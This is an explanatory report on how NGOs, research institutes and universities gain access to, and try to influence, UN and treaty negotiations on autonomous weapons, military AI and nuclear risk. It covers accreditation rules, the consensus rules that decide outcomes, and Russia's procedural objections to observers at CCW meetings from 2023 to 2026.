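# Civil society and academia in norms on military AI and nuclear risk: access, accreditation and public pressure

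## Who takes part, and where are weapons rules made?

Diplomats use "civil society" to mean organisations outside government and business, including campaigns, charities, professional bodies and, in much United Nations practice, universities. Governments, not civil society, vote on weapons resolutions and sign weapons treaties, but people outside government have tried to shape those rules since the 1860s, when a small committee of Geneva citizens persuaded European states to spare wounded soldiers and the medics who treated them. For about 15 years, some civil society organisations have worked on artificial intelligence, at first on weapons that pick their own targets and later on AI throughout the armed forces, including nuclear forces.

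### The outsiders and what they want

A campaign coalition unites many non-governmental organisations (NGOs) behind one demand. Stop Killer Robots is the main coalition on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Its members want new international law that keeps the use of force under human control. In August 2026, the coalition counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from a text that diplomats had already drafted (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

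Research institutes mostly supply analysis and leave the campaigning to others. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an unusual outsider because it belongs to the UN and governments pay for much of its work. Its job is to connect researchers with officials. In the foreword to *Thinking Outside the Box in Multilateral Disarmament and Arms Control Negotiations*, edited by Borrie and Martin Randin (2006), Patricia Lewis, then the institute's director, called the varied perspectives of deminers, medical staff and activists critical to the success of the 1997 landmine treaty. Lewis did not argue the point at length there.

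University scholars have no common programme. Some study the relevant law or engineering, some advise governments, and some organise. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, dates the first efforts at global regulation of military AI to about 2009, when a group of academics formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Scientists' associations are older. The best known, Pugwash, began in 1957 as a meeting of scientists from both sides of the Cold War and still focuses mainly on nuclear weapons.

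Unlike campaign groups, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate from states. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, trace it to Henry Dunant, a Genevese banker who was so shaken by the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped found the organisation and pressed for the first Geneva Convention. The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law, but states gave it specific tasks in the Geneva Conventions, such as visiting prisoners of war, and the UN General Assembly made it an observer in 1990. Since 2021, it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for limits on the rest.

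Regional organisations such as the European Union and the African Union are only technically outsiders, because their members are governments. They usually want a common position and a seat from which to state it. In treaty meetings, though, the EU can be classed as an observer, like the Red Cross and NGOs, which means it can attend but has no part in decisions. NGOs also need accreditation, which is formal permission to attend.

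### The forums and how they decide

Much of the diplomacy on weapons depends on consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two officials of the UN disarmament office, explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that consensus means the absence of a formal objection, which is a weaker condition than unanimity. A government can say for the record that it dislikes half a text and still let it through, but if it formally objects, the text is not adopted. They add that other governments opposed to a text sometimes stay silent when one government objects, so opposition looks less widespread than it is.

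The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all member states sit, works differently. It debates disarmament and international security and, as NTI's *United Nations First Committee* describes, recommends resolutions to the full Assembly. The Assembly's first resolution, on atomic energy in January 1946, came from this committee, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)*. Members vote often. Of the 63 proposals that the committee adopted in its 2025 session, Ebo and Prizeman count 49 that went to a vote, along with 160 votes on single paragraphs. A resolution can pass even when many states abstain. In 2025, one on assurances that nuclear powers will not attack states without nuclear weapons went through the committee with 120 in favour, none against and 62 abstaining, according to results published by Reaching Critical Will, the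 disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

Assembly resolutions are generally only recommendations, but the Assembly can convene a treaty conference, such as the 2017 one on nuclear weapons, or press another forum to act. In 2025, a First Committee resolution called on states to finish their draft elements on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The following autumn, 163 states backed a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

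The forum those resolutions addressed is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular types of weapon, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties can add a protocol, and their periodic review conference can decide to open negotiations on one, as ThePrint noted in March 2026. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement. ABC News made this point in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), its report on the November 2026 review conference, which agreed to two more years of discussion but made no commitment to binding rules.

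Between those conferences, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the detailed work on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the group as open to all parties, states outside the treaty, international organisations and NGOs, whereas many UN groups with that title consist of a limited number of appointed experts. The group cannot make law. Its mandate, repeated in a United Nations (2025) document on the parties' meetings, was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument, so a government could accept the elements and still refuse a treaty. In a United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair reports that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

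The Conference on Disarmament, also in Geneva, is meant to negotiate treaties. Reaching Critical Will lists 65 members. Rule 18 of the conference's rules of procedure requires consensus for all decisions, procedural as well as substantive. Canadian Pugwash Group's *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* says this gives every member a de facto veto even over the programme of work, so the conference cannot agree on what to negotiate. Its last treaty was the nuclear test ban of 1996, and even then members could not adopt the finished text by consensus. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote, with India against. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did much the same in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had objected at the negotiating conference.

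Nuclear weapons have two treaties with their own meetings. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) hold review conferences, which can agree on how to carry out the treaty and on further steps. Here the rules do permit a vote on substance. If efforts at consensus fail, the president can put a text to a vote after 48 hours. To pass, it needs two-thirds of those voting and at least a majority of all the states taking part. The parties have never adopted a decision that way. Most believe that a text adopted over a nuclear power's objection would carry little weight, so the conferences of 2015 and 2022 closed with no agreed outcome on substance. In 2015 the parties disagreed over a proposed zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia rejected wording on Ukraine.

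Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) chose to make decisions by vote. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. Its parties can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, without the NPT's waiting period, though they reached every decision at their first three meetings by consensus. None of the NPT's five recognised nuclear powers took part in the negotiations.

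That absence is the main argument for consensus. A majority of states can write a rule against a weapon, but it cannot make the states that own the weapon join. Ebo and Prizeman accept that measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. They are less sure that this holds for every rule of humanitarian law, and suggest that some rules might win broad support through more flexible procedures. It is debatable whether rules on autonomous weapons need such consent. These are conventional arms, which any state might acquire, but the states building the most advanced ones are among the least willing to accept limits.

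The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) avoid the problem by deciding very little. The Netherlands and South Korea began them in The Hague in 2023, and further summits took place in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Companies, academics and NGOs attend alongside officials. The hosts circulate a document of principles or recommended actions, and each government chooses whether to endorse it. There is no treaty to vote on, and nobody can veto the text. But endorsement is a political commitment with no legal force, and governments that don't endorse the text commit to nothing.

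### Three issues that people run together

Military AI and nuclear risk raise at least three separate questions, which newspapers tend to group together under "killer robots". A rule on one may not affect the others.

Autonomous weapons are the narrowest of these topics and have the longest diplomatic history, with meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The argument is about whether a person must judge the target at the moment of attack, and how closely. The draft text of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) would prohibit the use of systems that operate without "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", meaning that a person understands, directs and answers for each use of force.

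Military AI is a far wider category than autonomous weapons. It includes software that schedules repairs, translates intercepted calls, sifts drone footage or draws up a list of suggested targets. If a program proposes a building to strike and an officer approves it after a few seconds, the program is probably not an autonomous weapon under most definitions, because a human decided. A ban on such weapons could therefore fail to cover it, yet the worry about human judgement is nearly the same. The REAIM summits deal with this broader field, and more recently so does the First Committee.

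Nuclear command and control covers the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack, decide on a response and send orders to their forces. Where AI is used in these systems, a single false alarm could matter more than many bad targeting suggestions. The usual proposal is that a person, never a machine, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Chesterman, reviewing a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, notes that this rule seems to be gaining support, while most global rule-making on AI remains non-binding. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, so the subject falls outside its usual work. Governments raise it at NPT meetings, in the First Committee and in talks between nuclear powers, but no standing forum is devoted solely to it.

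### What a norm is and how one spreads

Because binding law is so hard to get, much of the effort goes into norms. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, in this case states. Scholars can't observe a norm directly, but they can observe governments justifying what they do. In their example, the United States kept giving reasons in the 1990s why it had to go on using landmines in Korea, which it would not have needed to do if there had been no norm against them. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the norm from the behaviour because otherwise it would be circular to say that the norm changed what anyone did.

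In their account, a successful norm goes through three stages. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" such as Dunant try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong. They need an organisation to work from and a way of naming the problem that other people will take up. They also have to contend with existing norms. Dunant's colleagues, for example, had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war.

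If enough states accept a norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows. Governments then adopt it faster, often without pressure at home, because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society or because their neighbours have adopted it. For example, it took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, but some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. Few governments today would debate whether medics deserve protection in war, even if some armies fail to protect them.

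Finnemore and Sikkink say a norm reaches its tipping point only after at least roughly a third of all states adopt it, and that it matters which states do. A "critical" state is one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, so a landmine producer counts for more than a country that never had landmines. They admit that scholars had no theory of why tipping happens and could not predict when it would. Many norms never reach the tipping point. The temperance movement, for example, failed even though it shared many of its organisers with the campaign for women's suffrage.

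Over 70 states are ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. That is more than a third of the UN's 193 members, and the 66 of them that belong to the CCW are just over half of its parties. But the one-third figure is hard to apply here, because readiness to negotiate is some way short of accepting a rule. The United States and Russia, which campaigners accuse of blocking stronger language, are also critical states on almost any reading. Their opposition may not prevent a norm from spreading. The political scientist Margarita Petrova, who studied the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, argues that a norm can take off *because* great powers oppose it, provided NGOs and a group of leading states actively push it forward. Both of her cases succeeded, however, so they cannot show how often the same approach fails.

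### Inside work and outside work

Organisations that want to influence governments can work inside the meetings or outside them. Those inside brief delegations, suggest wording, supply technical or legal expertise, and keep track of who said what, which matters because small delegations cannot follow everything. Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* offers subscribers a regular report on the year's sessions, from the expert group in March to the review conference in November.

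Outside work targets the public and the press, and through them politicians. It includes petitions, demonstrations, reports that name offenders, and sometimes deliberate breaches of accepted conduct. Suffragettes chained themselves to fences and broke the windows of government buildings, and Finnemore and Sikkink argue that such conduct can be useful when a norm is new and the standard of proper behavior is still in dispute. NGOs can rarely force a powerful state to do anything, so they rely on information and access to people who will listen to it.

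Most of the larger groups work directly with governments and also apply public pressure. Stop Killer Robots sends governments detailed requests on procedure and also runs a petition and a youth art contest. The ICRC teaches the laws of war to soldiers and has at times publicised violations to pressure the offenders. The two kinds of work can conflict, though. A diplomat may share a draft with an adviser who keeps it confidential but not with one who talks to reporters, and a government that a campaign has publicly criticised may help decide whether that campaign can attend the next meeting.

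## How does an outside organisation get into the room?

An NGO that expects to attend UN meetings for years usually applies for consultative status, a standing accreditation from the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). The legal basis is Article 71 of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to "make suitable arrangements for consultation" with NGOs on matters within its competence. Those matters are economic and social, while the General Assembly and the Security Council deal with weapons, so a campaign on autonomous weapons gets its accreditation from a body that doesn't handle its subject. Many disarmament meetings also have their own admission procedures, some of which are easier.

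### Consultative status

The current rules come from ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), or resolution 1996/31. An applicant needs a headquarters, an executive officer, a democratically adopted constitution and some way for members to hold its leaders to account. Its money should come mainly from members or national affiliates. An applicant funded mainly from other sources has to explain why, and all applicants must declare any government support. A medical association with paying members can meet these conditions more easily than a research institute funded by grants. The UN also consults a national organisation's home government before admitting it, and the organisation can respond to the government's views.

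Consultative status has three classes. General status is for large international organisations whose work covers most of the Council's agenda. Special status is for organisations with expertise in a few fields, and the Roster is for those that might occasionally make a useful contribution. NGOs with general status can propose agenda items and circulate statements of up to 2,000 words. Those with special status can circulate statements of up to 500 words to the Council and 1,500 to its commissions. NGOs in both classes can observe any public meeting of the Council, while those on the Roster can attend meetings in their own field.

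For work on weapons, these privileges matter less than the grounds pass that comes with status. Anyone with a valid pass can sit in on the First Committee, according to *NGO Participation in Multilateral and Multistakeholder Forums* (Kumar and Pytlak, 2020), a guide that two NGO staff members wrote to argue for wider access. Status also reduces the paperwork for many other meetings.

Applications go to the Committee on NGOs, which has 19 member governments elected by the Council. Its members read the file, question the applicant and recommend it, reject it or defer it to a later session. The full Council makes the final decision. A government that dislikes an applicant seldom has to oppose it openly, because one more question about its budget or partners can delay the application for months. One organisation in the Philippines, deferred since January 2018, waited until 2026 for a recommendation.

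At its May 2026 session, the committee had 102 new applications and 361 previously deferred ones, according to a United Nations transcript. It recommended 90 organisations and deferred 322, its vice-chair told members, according to another United Nations transcript. Two years earlier it had recommended 103 out of 476, according to ECOSOC's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2024 resumed session* (2024). fundsforNGOs' *UN NGO Committee Approves Just 5% of Deferred Consultative Status Applications* (2026) reports that the 2026 approval rate was the lowest ever and that only 5% of deferred applications succeeded. If that 5% refers to the 361 previously deferred applications, about 18 of them were recommended, and about 70 of the 90 recommendations went to new applicants. An application that fails the first time would then have poor prospects, though some of the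 deferred applications may really be incomplete.

The committee admits many organisations. The United Nations counted more than 6,494 NGOs with consultative status in 2025, compared with 41 in 1946. Delay mostly hurts groups that at least one member government wants to keep out. The full Council can overrule the committee, as it did in 2016 to admit the Committee to Protect Journalists, but an applicant needs friendly governments to force a vote. Member states can also suspend or withdraw status.

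### What counts as access

A grounds pass lets a person onto the site, but what they can do there depends on further permissions. An organisation may be able to watch open sessions but not speak, or receive official documents but not submit its own papers. It may be allowed to speak for three minutes about general principles without having seen the draft that delegates are discussing. Whatever its permissions, it usually has to leave when the chair closes the meeting to outsiders, which tends to happen when governments start negotiating the wording.

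Ferrari, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising para.4 of the UNGA Resolution (A/RES/75/240)*, report that NGOs had a large presence at the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations in 2012 and 2013, where they lobbied delegations, briefed the press and held events. As the talks went on, the chair moved to closed sessions and called some meetings late at night, when there was less interpretation for delegates who needed it.

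Governments can separate outsiders from the bargaining in gentler ways. The chair of the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons held online consultations between its sessions, usually meeting the parties and observers separately. NGOs could give their views but couldn't hear how governments answered each other. On 28 May 2025 the two groups met together. Varella (2025) welcomed the change in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, although the chair planned to return to separate meetings for the next three consultations.

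The table compares seven forums. The rows on the CCW, the NPT and the First Committee draw mainly on Kumar and Pytlak, so some details there reflect practice in 2020. The row on the Arms Trade Treaty follows Ferrari and colleagues. None of these forums gives NGOs a right to attend closed sessions.

| Forum | Getting in | Speaking | Papers and drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCW expert group (GGE) | Letter of application; no need for consultative status | In most sessions | Drafts online; NGOs can submit working papers |
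| NPT meetings | Application, open to objection by states | One session set aside for NGOs | Official documents; NGO material on a table near the door |
| Conference on Disarmament | Public gallery at open plenaries | No right to speak | Secretariat keeps NGO letters for delegations that ask |
| First Committee | UN grounds pass | One 90-minute session, usually one statement per topic | NGO material on a table near the door |
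| TPNW meetings | Treaty text provides for inviting "relevant" NGOs as observers | During debates, after states | NGOs can submit working papers |
| Arms Trade Treaty negotiations, 2012–13 | Application, with extra information from NGOs without consultative status | One session, with the option of more time | Official documents; NGO material outside the room |
| UN cyber talks, 2021–25 | Notice from NGOs with consultative status; any state could veto others | One session set aside for outsiders | Written contributions |

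The CCW's expert group is among the most open of the seven, even though the treaty deals with weapons and any party can block a decision. But much of that openness is custom. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that, ahead of the November 2026 review conference, diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observers speak.

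The First Committee is easy to enter but gives NGOs very little time to speak. Two organisations coordinate the 90-minute NGO session, and the main network working on each topic usually speaks for everyone. In October 2026, for example, the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity, drafted a joint statement on the environment and security, and Melissa Bushi of Pace University in New York read it out (CEOBS, *Joint CSO statement to the UNGA on the Environment, peace and security*, 2026). Until 2016, the NGO session came at the end of the thematic debate, just before voting. NGOs complained that this was too late to change anyone's mind, and states moved it earlier.

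### The veto in the cyber talks

"No objection" rules are common in disarmament, but their effect depends on what happens after a government objects. Under the Arms Trade Treaty's rules of procedure, as Kumar and Pytlak describe them, the president of the annual conference refers an objection to the whole conference for a decision, and the applicant can attend provisionally until then. A government that wants to keep an NGO out therefore has to persuade other governments.

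The first round of UN talks on cyber security, which began in 2019, was meant to be an open forum, yet Kumar and Pytlak report that governments consistently excluded important non-governmental participants from its substantive sessions. Non-governmental groups did get a three-day informal meeting in December 2019, and Ferrari and colleagues trace several passages in the final report to that meeting, including one on how cyber threats affect vulnerable groups differently. The mandate for the second round, from 2021 to 2025, said states "may decide to interact, as appropriate" with businesses, NGOs and academia, but did not require them to.

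After months of argument, states settled the terms in April 2022. NGOs with consultative status could attend if they notified the secretariat, while other applicants could attend only if no state objected. Objections were final, and states did not have to give a reason. That July, Russia blocked more than two dozen applicants and Ukraine blocked several Russian ones. Consultative status mattered far more in these talks than in the CCW because it protected NGOs from the veto. Many technology companies and university centres working on cyber security lacked it.

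### Channels that need less accreditation

Written submissions are the easiest route. When the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General for a report, it often tells him to collect the views of outsiders as well as governments. An organisation can email its views without entering a UN building, but no government has to answer or even read them. The 2024 report on autonomous weapons drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and another 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The General Assembly then noted in a resolution that the report reflected those outside views, including those of scientists and industry.

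Side events are talks and briefings that organisations hold in the same building, usually at lunchtime. They bring delegates and specialists together, and they work best when a government co-hosts. At the CCW expert group's March 2026 session, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and Canada's defence department presented a report on the procurement of military AI, according to the programme published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). In September, the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO and a German political foundation held an event on human control. Side events have no formal standing, so delegates can ask questions there that would commit their governments if asked in the main session.

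A seat on a national delegation gives an outsider the most access. During the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations, some governments brought NGO specialists onto their delegations as technical experts, so they could stay for closed sessions. Ferrari and colleagues say the specialists' advice was useful in drafting the treaty. But the specialists attended as part of a government's team, and only at its invitation.

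The REAIM summits routinely include outsiders, and did so again in February 2026, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026). An academic doesn't need consultative status to take part, though the host decides who comes. Governments have less to protect by keeping people out because no treaty is at stake.

### The General Assembly's meetings on autonomous weapons and military AI

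In December 2024 the General Assembly called two days of informal consultations on autonomous weapons, for 12 and 13 May 2025 in New York. The resolution opened them to the "full participation" of all states, regional organisations, the Red Cross and civil society, including scientists and industry. Outside organisations still had to apply by 30 April with a request on official letterhead, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Those without consultative status also had to describe their purpose, programmes and any past dealings with the UN.

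Once admitted, outside organisations could speak on the substance. The statements UNODA posted include those of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Privacy International, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and a disarmament institute at Pace University. Outsiders also gave some of the opening briefings. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots spoke after the UN official who introduced the Secretary-General's report, and Laura Bruun of SIPRI opened the session on law. NGOs appear under nearly every topic, from ethics to security.

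A year later the Assembly held its first meeting on military AI as a whole, an "informal exchange" in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. In an April letter to academia and civil society, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Nakamitsu (2026), quoted the terms, which again allowed full participation and this time named academia separately. The May agenda, in UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), gave states an hour to present their initiatives, then an hour to everyone else, including UN bodies, the Red Cross, universities and companies. Outsiders could take the floor in other sessions too. Stop Killer Robots' publications list, *Research and resources*, includes a statement to the session on next steps, where governments discussed what the Assembly should do in the autumn.

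Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants heard from government and academic experts, and that many governments and civil society groups worried that AI leaves commanders less time for judgement. The United States did not attend, and Russia's representative opposed any binding measures. The only formal product planned was a factual summary for the First Committee.

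States were generous with speaking time partly because neither meeting had a text to adopt, so an NGO could say what it liked without affecting a government's legal position. The June 2026 agenda included the question of how future discussions could take in outside views "while preserving State-led decision making". If the Assembly ever opens treaty negotiations, it will have to decide on participation again, and allowing "full participation" in an informal exchange does not oblige it to allow the same in negotiations.

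### A university centre comments on a draft

Suppose a university centre with four staff and no consultative status had wanted to comment on the CCW expert group's draft in 2026. It could easily have found the text on the group's UNODA page, which includes a 5 June version of the "rolling text" (the chair's working draft) and a draft final report that the chair circulated on 7 July. The centre would have had almost eight weeks to study the report before the second session began on 31 August.

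Next, the organisation would have applied to attend. The instructions for the 2019 session, which Kumar and Pytlak quote, told applicants to send UNODA's Geneva branch a letter on official letterhead with the names and titles of attendees, plus a mission statement or summary of the organisation's work. Newcomers to the CCW also had to list earlier dealings with the UN on disarmament. This could be difficult for a new centre, though a submission to one of the Secretary-General's reports would presumably help.

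The centre could then have put its argument in writing. A numbered working paper goes on the record, and the 2026 documents include one from an outside body, the Human Flag Association, alongside papers from Egypt, Türkiye and the Red Cross. But a delegate with 20 paragraphs to clear in a week is more likely to use a single page with the paragraph number, the replacement wording and a two-sentence explanation of what would change. The centre would have done well to write both, and to send the short version to a few sympathetic delegations before they fixed their instructions.

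Timing would have mattered a great deal in the room. On 31 August the chair circulated new suggestions on paragraph 25, which concerned how to characterise an autonomous weapon. Stop Killer Robots' statement on that paragraph is dated the next day. The campaign also addressed the paragraphs on human control on 1 September, and two further paragraphs over the following days. A single academic could respond this quickly on one paragraph, perhaps two. Someone who stayed at home could watch the recorded sessions on UN Web TV, but could not speak to a delegate in the corridor.

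The chair circulated a revised draft report on 3 September, and the group adopted its final report the next day. By then, the centre could get a word changed only if a government proposed the change and no other government objected. Its best chance was a delegation that had liked the one-page note in August and was willing to propose the centre's wording, probably without crediting it.

### Visas, money and who turns up

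People accredited to attend a meeting may still need a visa to enter the host country. Under the 1947 agreement on the UN's headquarters, the United States must not impede the travel of NGO representatives whose organisations have consultative status. An academic whose centre has only a one-off accreditation can't rely on that clause. Even representatives covered by it may have trouble getting a visa, since the United States has refused visas to government officials, including Palestinian leaders before the General Assembly's 2025 session. Geneva is easier for many people to reach, but citizens of most African and many Asian countries need a visa for Switzerland.

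The UN's timetable can make this worse. For the May 2025 consultations, registration closed 12 days before the meeting, and UNODA circulated an updated programme on the day of the deadline. For the expert group's second session in 2026, the notice on how to attend was published on 29 June, nine weeks before it began. A researcher from Nairobi had to arrange accreditation, a visa appointment, a flight in August and a week's hotel in Geneva, one of Europe's most expensive cities, while a researcher already there could take a tram. The group met for two separate weeks that year, so anyone travelling to both had to pay for the trip twice.

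Ferrari and colleagues found the same problem in the UN's 2015 review of internet policy. Both official consultations took place in New York, so many groups couldn't attend for financial and practical reasons. Online meetings and written submissions make it easier to take part, but they don't replace a week of conversations with delegates.

Groups from rich countries therefore carry more weight than their numbers would suggest. David Atwood, who worked on disarmament at the Quaker UN Office in Geneva, wrote in UNIDIR's *NGOs as Partners* (2002) that the large community of groups working on nuclear disarmament was mostly northern. In the same issue, the Norwegian official Steffen Kongstad warned that well-financed or vocal NGOs could push governments into bad policies while representing few people. The NGO and academic statements posted from the May 2025 consultations came almost entirely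 from organisations run from Europe or North America. These statements somewhat overstate the imbalance, because Stop Killer Robots has member groups on every inhabited continent and some speakers may not have submitted a text. But a coalition's members in Lagos or Manila still depend on its staff to decide who travels.

Atwood later wrote, in a chapter for Borrie and Martin Randin, that NGOs working on security also rely heavily on government funding, so the same government may fund the activists who lobby it and decide how long they can speak.

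### What is access worth?

In that 2006 chapter, Atwood questioned many NGOs' assumption that they needed a formal role in negotiations to be effective. By then he directed the Quaker office and had spent 11 years in Geneva. He had seen NGOs work closely with governments on the landmine treaty and had expected other forums to follow. Almost none did, and he thought some governments were determined never to allow such close cooperation again.

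The exception was the CCW, whose parties gave NGOs much the same involvement in its work on unexploded munitions and other mines as they had had on landmines. Atwood judged the results "not notably successful", because the parties still decided by consensus. He suspected that NGOs had let the process co-opt them by accepting, in return for seats, rules that prevented much from happening.

Atwood also noticed that governments gave NGOs less room the more they saw a weapon as a matter of national security. NGOs had the most room on landmines, less on small arms, and the least in the Conference on Disarmament. In 2006 the Conference's members could not agree to let NGOs address them, and they could not agree on a work programme either. If this pattern holds, nuclear command systems and the most advanced military AI should be among the hardest subjects for outsiders to reach.

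Atwood argued that access has some value but that NGOs should look elsewhere for most of their influence. Public pressure works mainly at home, on national governments. Around the negotiations, he recommended a quieter role, which he called "being in the middle by being at the edge". An organisation with no vote and no territory to defend can bring diplomats together for private talks, keep their confidence and help them break a deadlock. It has to give up publicity, because the diplomats will stop coming if it claims credit.

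This is close to what the Quaker office already did, and Atwood admitted that his evidence was impressions from one city. He also allowed that the failed 2006 conference on small arms might have gone better if states had let NGOs into the real discussions years earlier. So he thought access had some value but could do little when the decision rule stayed the same.

The talks on autonomous weapons fit his argument quite well. Campaigners could read the drafts, comment on them paragraph by paragraph and hold briefings down the corridor, but in November 2026 the parties agreed only to keep talking. That outcome doesn't show that the access achieved nothing, because one determined government could have blocked a treaty mandate however good the NGOs' advice was.

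## Why do governments restrict observers, and what follows when they do?

A single government can block a CCW meeting as well as a CCW treaty, because both require consensus. Delegates have to adopt an agenda and confirm the rules of procedure before they discuss any weapon. This used to take a few minutes, but since 2023 Russia has repeatedly withheld its consent because it wants limits on when observers speak and what they say.

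### The dispute from 2023 to 2026

The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since the first review conference in 1995. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2022) lists the EU's delegate as the second speaker in the general debate, ahead of nearly all the treaty's parties. That annual meeting took place in November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the EU used this speech and later ones to condemn the war.

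A year later, on the first day of the November 2023 meeting, Russia said observers should speak only in "informal mode", in which delegates keep talking in the same room but outside the official proceedings. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, name 22 governments that wanted to keep the existing practice, including the United States, Mexico and South Korea. The chair, Federico Villegas of Argentina, offered several compromises over a full day, and Russia rejected them all. The whole meeting then went ahead informally, which was more than Russia had asked for. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* called this unprecedented. On the last day, observers had to leave while governments discussed the report and a new mandate for the expert group on autonomous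 weapons.

In November 2024 Russia proposed more precise terms. Observers could attend and submit papers, but each could speak only once, informally, after the parties had finished with every substantive item, and only in a "nonpoliticized manner". *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) lists 11 governments that rejected this. Austria pointed out that if a speech went too far, a party could already raise a point of order, which asks the chair to enforce the rules. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the authority to reinterpret the rules so heavily, since this came close to amending them. Niger, which is affected by the weapons the treaty covers, wanted to move on to the substantive discussion.

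After several hours behind closed doors, the meeting switched to an informal format again, this time without the UN webcast. Observers fared better than the year before. Campaigners stayed in the room and took part on the second and third days, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024), although the chair of the expert group held a separate meeting on the draft text for parties only. Delegates then argued at length over how the final report should describe the switch to an informal format. Russia wanted it to say that the parties had decided on the switch, while most speakers called it a practical arrangement that the chair had proposed because there was no consensus. They agreed to say that nobody had objected to the chair's proposal and that it set no precedent.

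In 2025 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) cut their annual meeting from three days to one, and it lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella's (2025) *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. The official United Nations report lists the EU and the Red Cross among the participants, but delegates had skipped the general debate, so attending was of very little use. The parties also struggled to find a president for the 2026 review conference. The Eastern European states gave up their turn, which Varella found unsurprising after the disputes over procedure, and the Non-Aligned Movement had no candidate. In June 2026 the Western group nominated Julian Thöni, Switzerland's disarmament ambassador.

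Thöni got the conference's preparatory committee past the problem by responding vaguely to Russia's conditions, so that each side could interpret the outcome in its own way. Russia told the committee that chapter 10 of the rules, which covers observers, gives them no automatic right to speak, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). Russia would confirm the rules for that session only, on the understanding that observers kept to their specialism and accused no party of anything. If they ignored this, the confirmation would be "null and void". Thöni took note of the remarks, promised to uphold the rights of delegations, and asked whether anyone objected to the rules, and nobody did.

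That approach failed in November. On 12 and 13 November 2026, parties to two of the CCW's protocols, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines and booby traps, held their annual conferences. Russia made its consent to the agenda, the rules and the organisation of work depend on three conditions, which Løvold quotes from the UN's transcripts:

- Observers would speak only in a single segment at the end of the day.
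- They would speak "in a non-politicised manner".
- If any party reported a breach, the entire segment "will be stopped".

Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, called this "a prospective veto" on observers' statements. Several EU members, including Germany, said that letting a single delegation end the segment would "upend the powers" of the conference president. The United Kingdom objected to putting observers last, saying this "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States and Panama also objected to the conditions. Both conferences ended without adopting an agenda.

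Diplomats looked for a compromise over the weekend but did not find one in time. On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session of the review conference, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The talks then went off camera. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol earlier in the week, before the final bargaining, so the talks did reach autonomous weapons. It does not say on what terms delegations got round the agenda dispute or which sessions observers could attend, but it describes the bargaining over the final text, which ran from Friday into the early hours of Saturday, as a closed-door meeting.

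### A quarrel with the European Union

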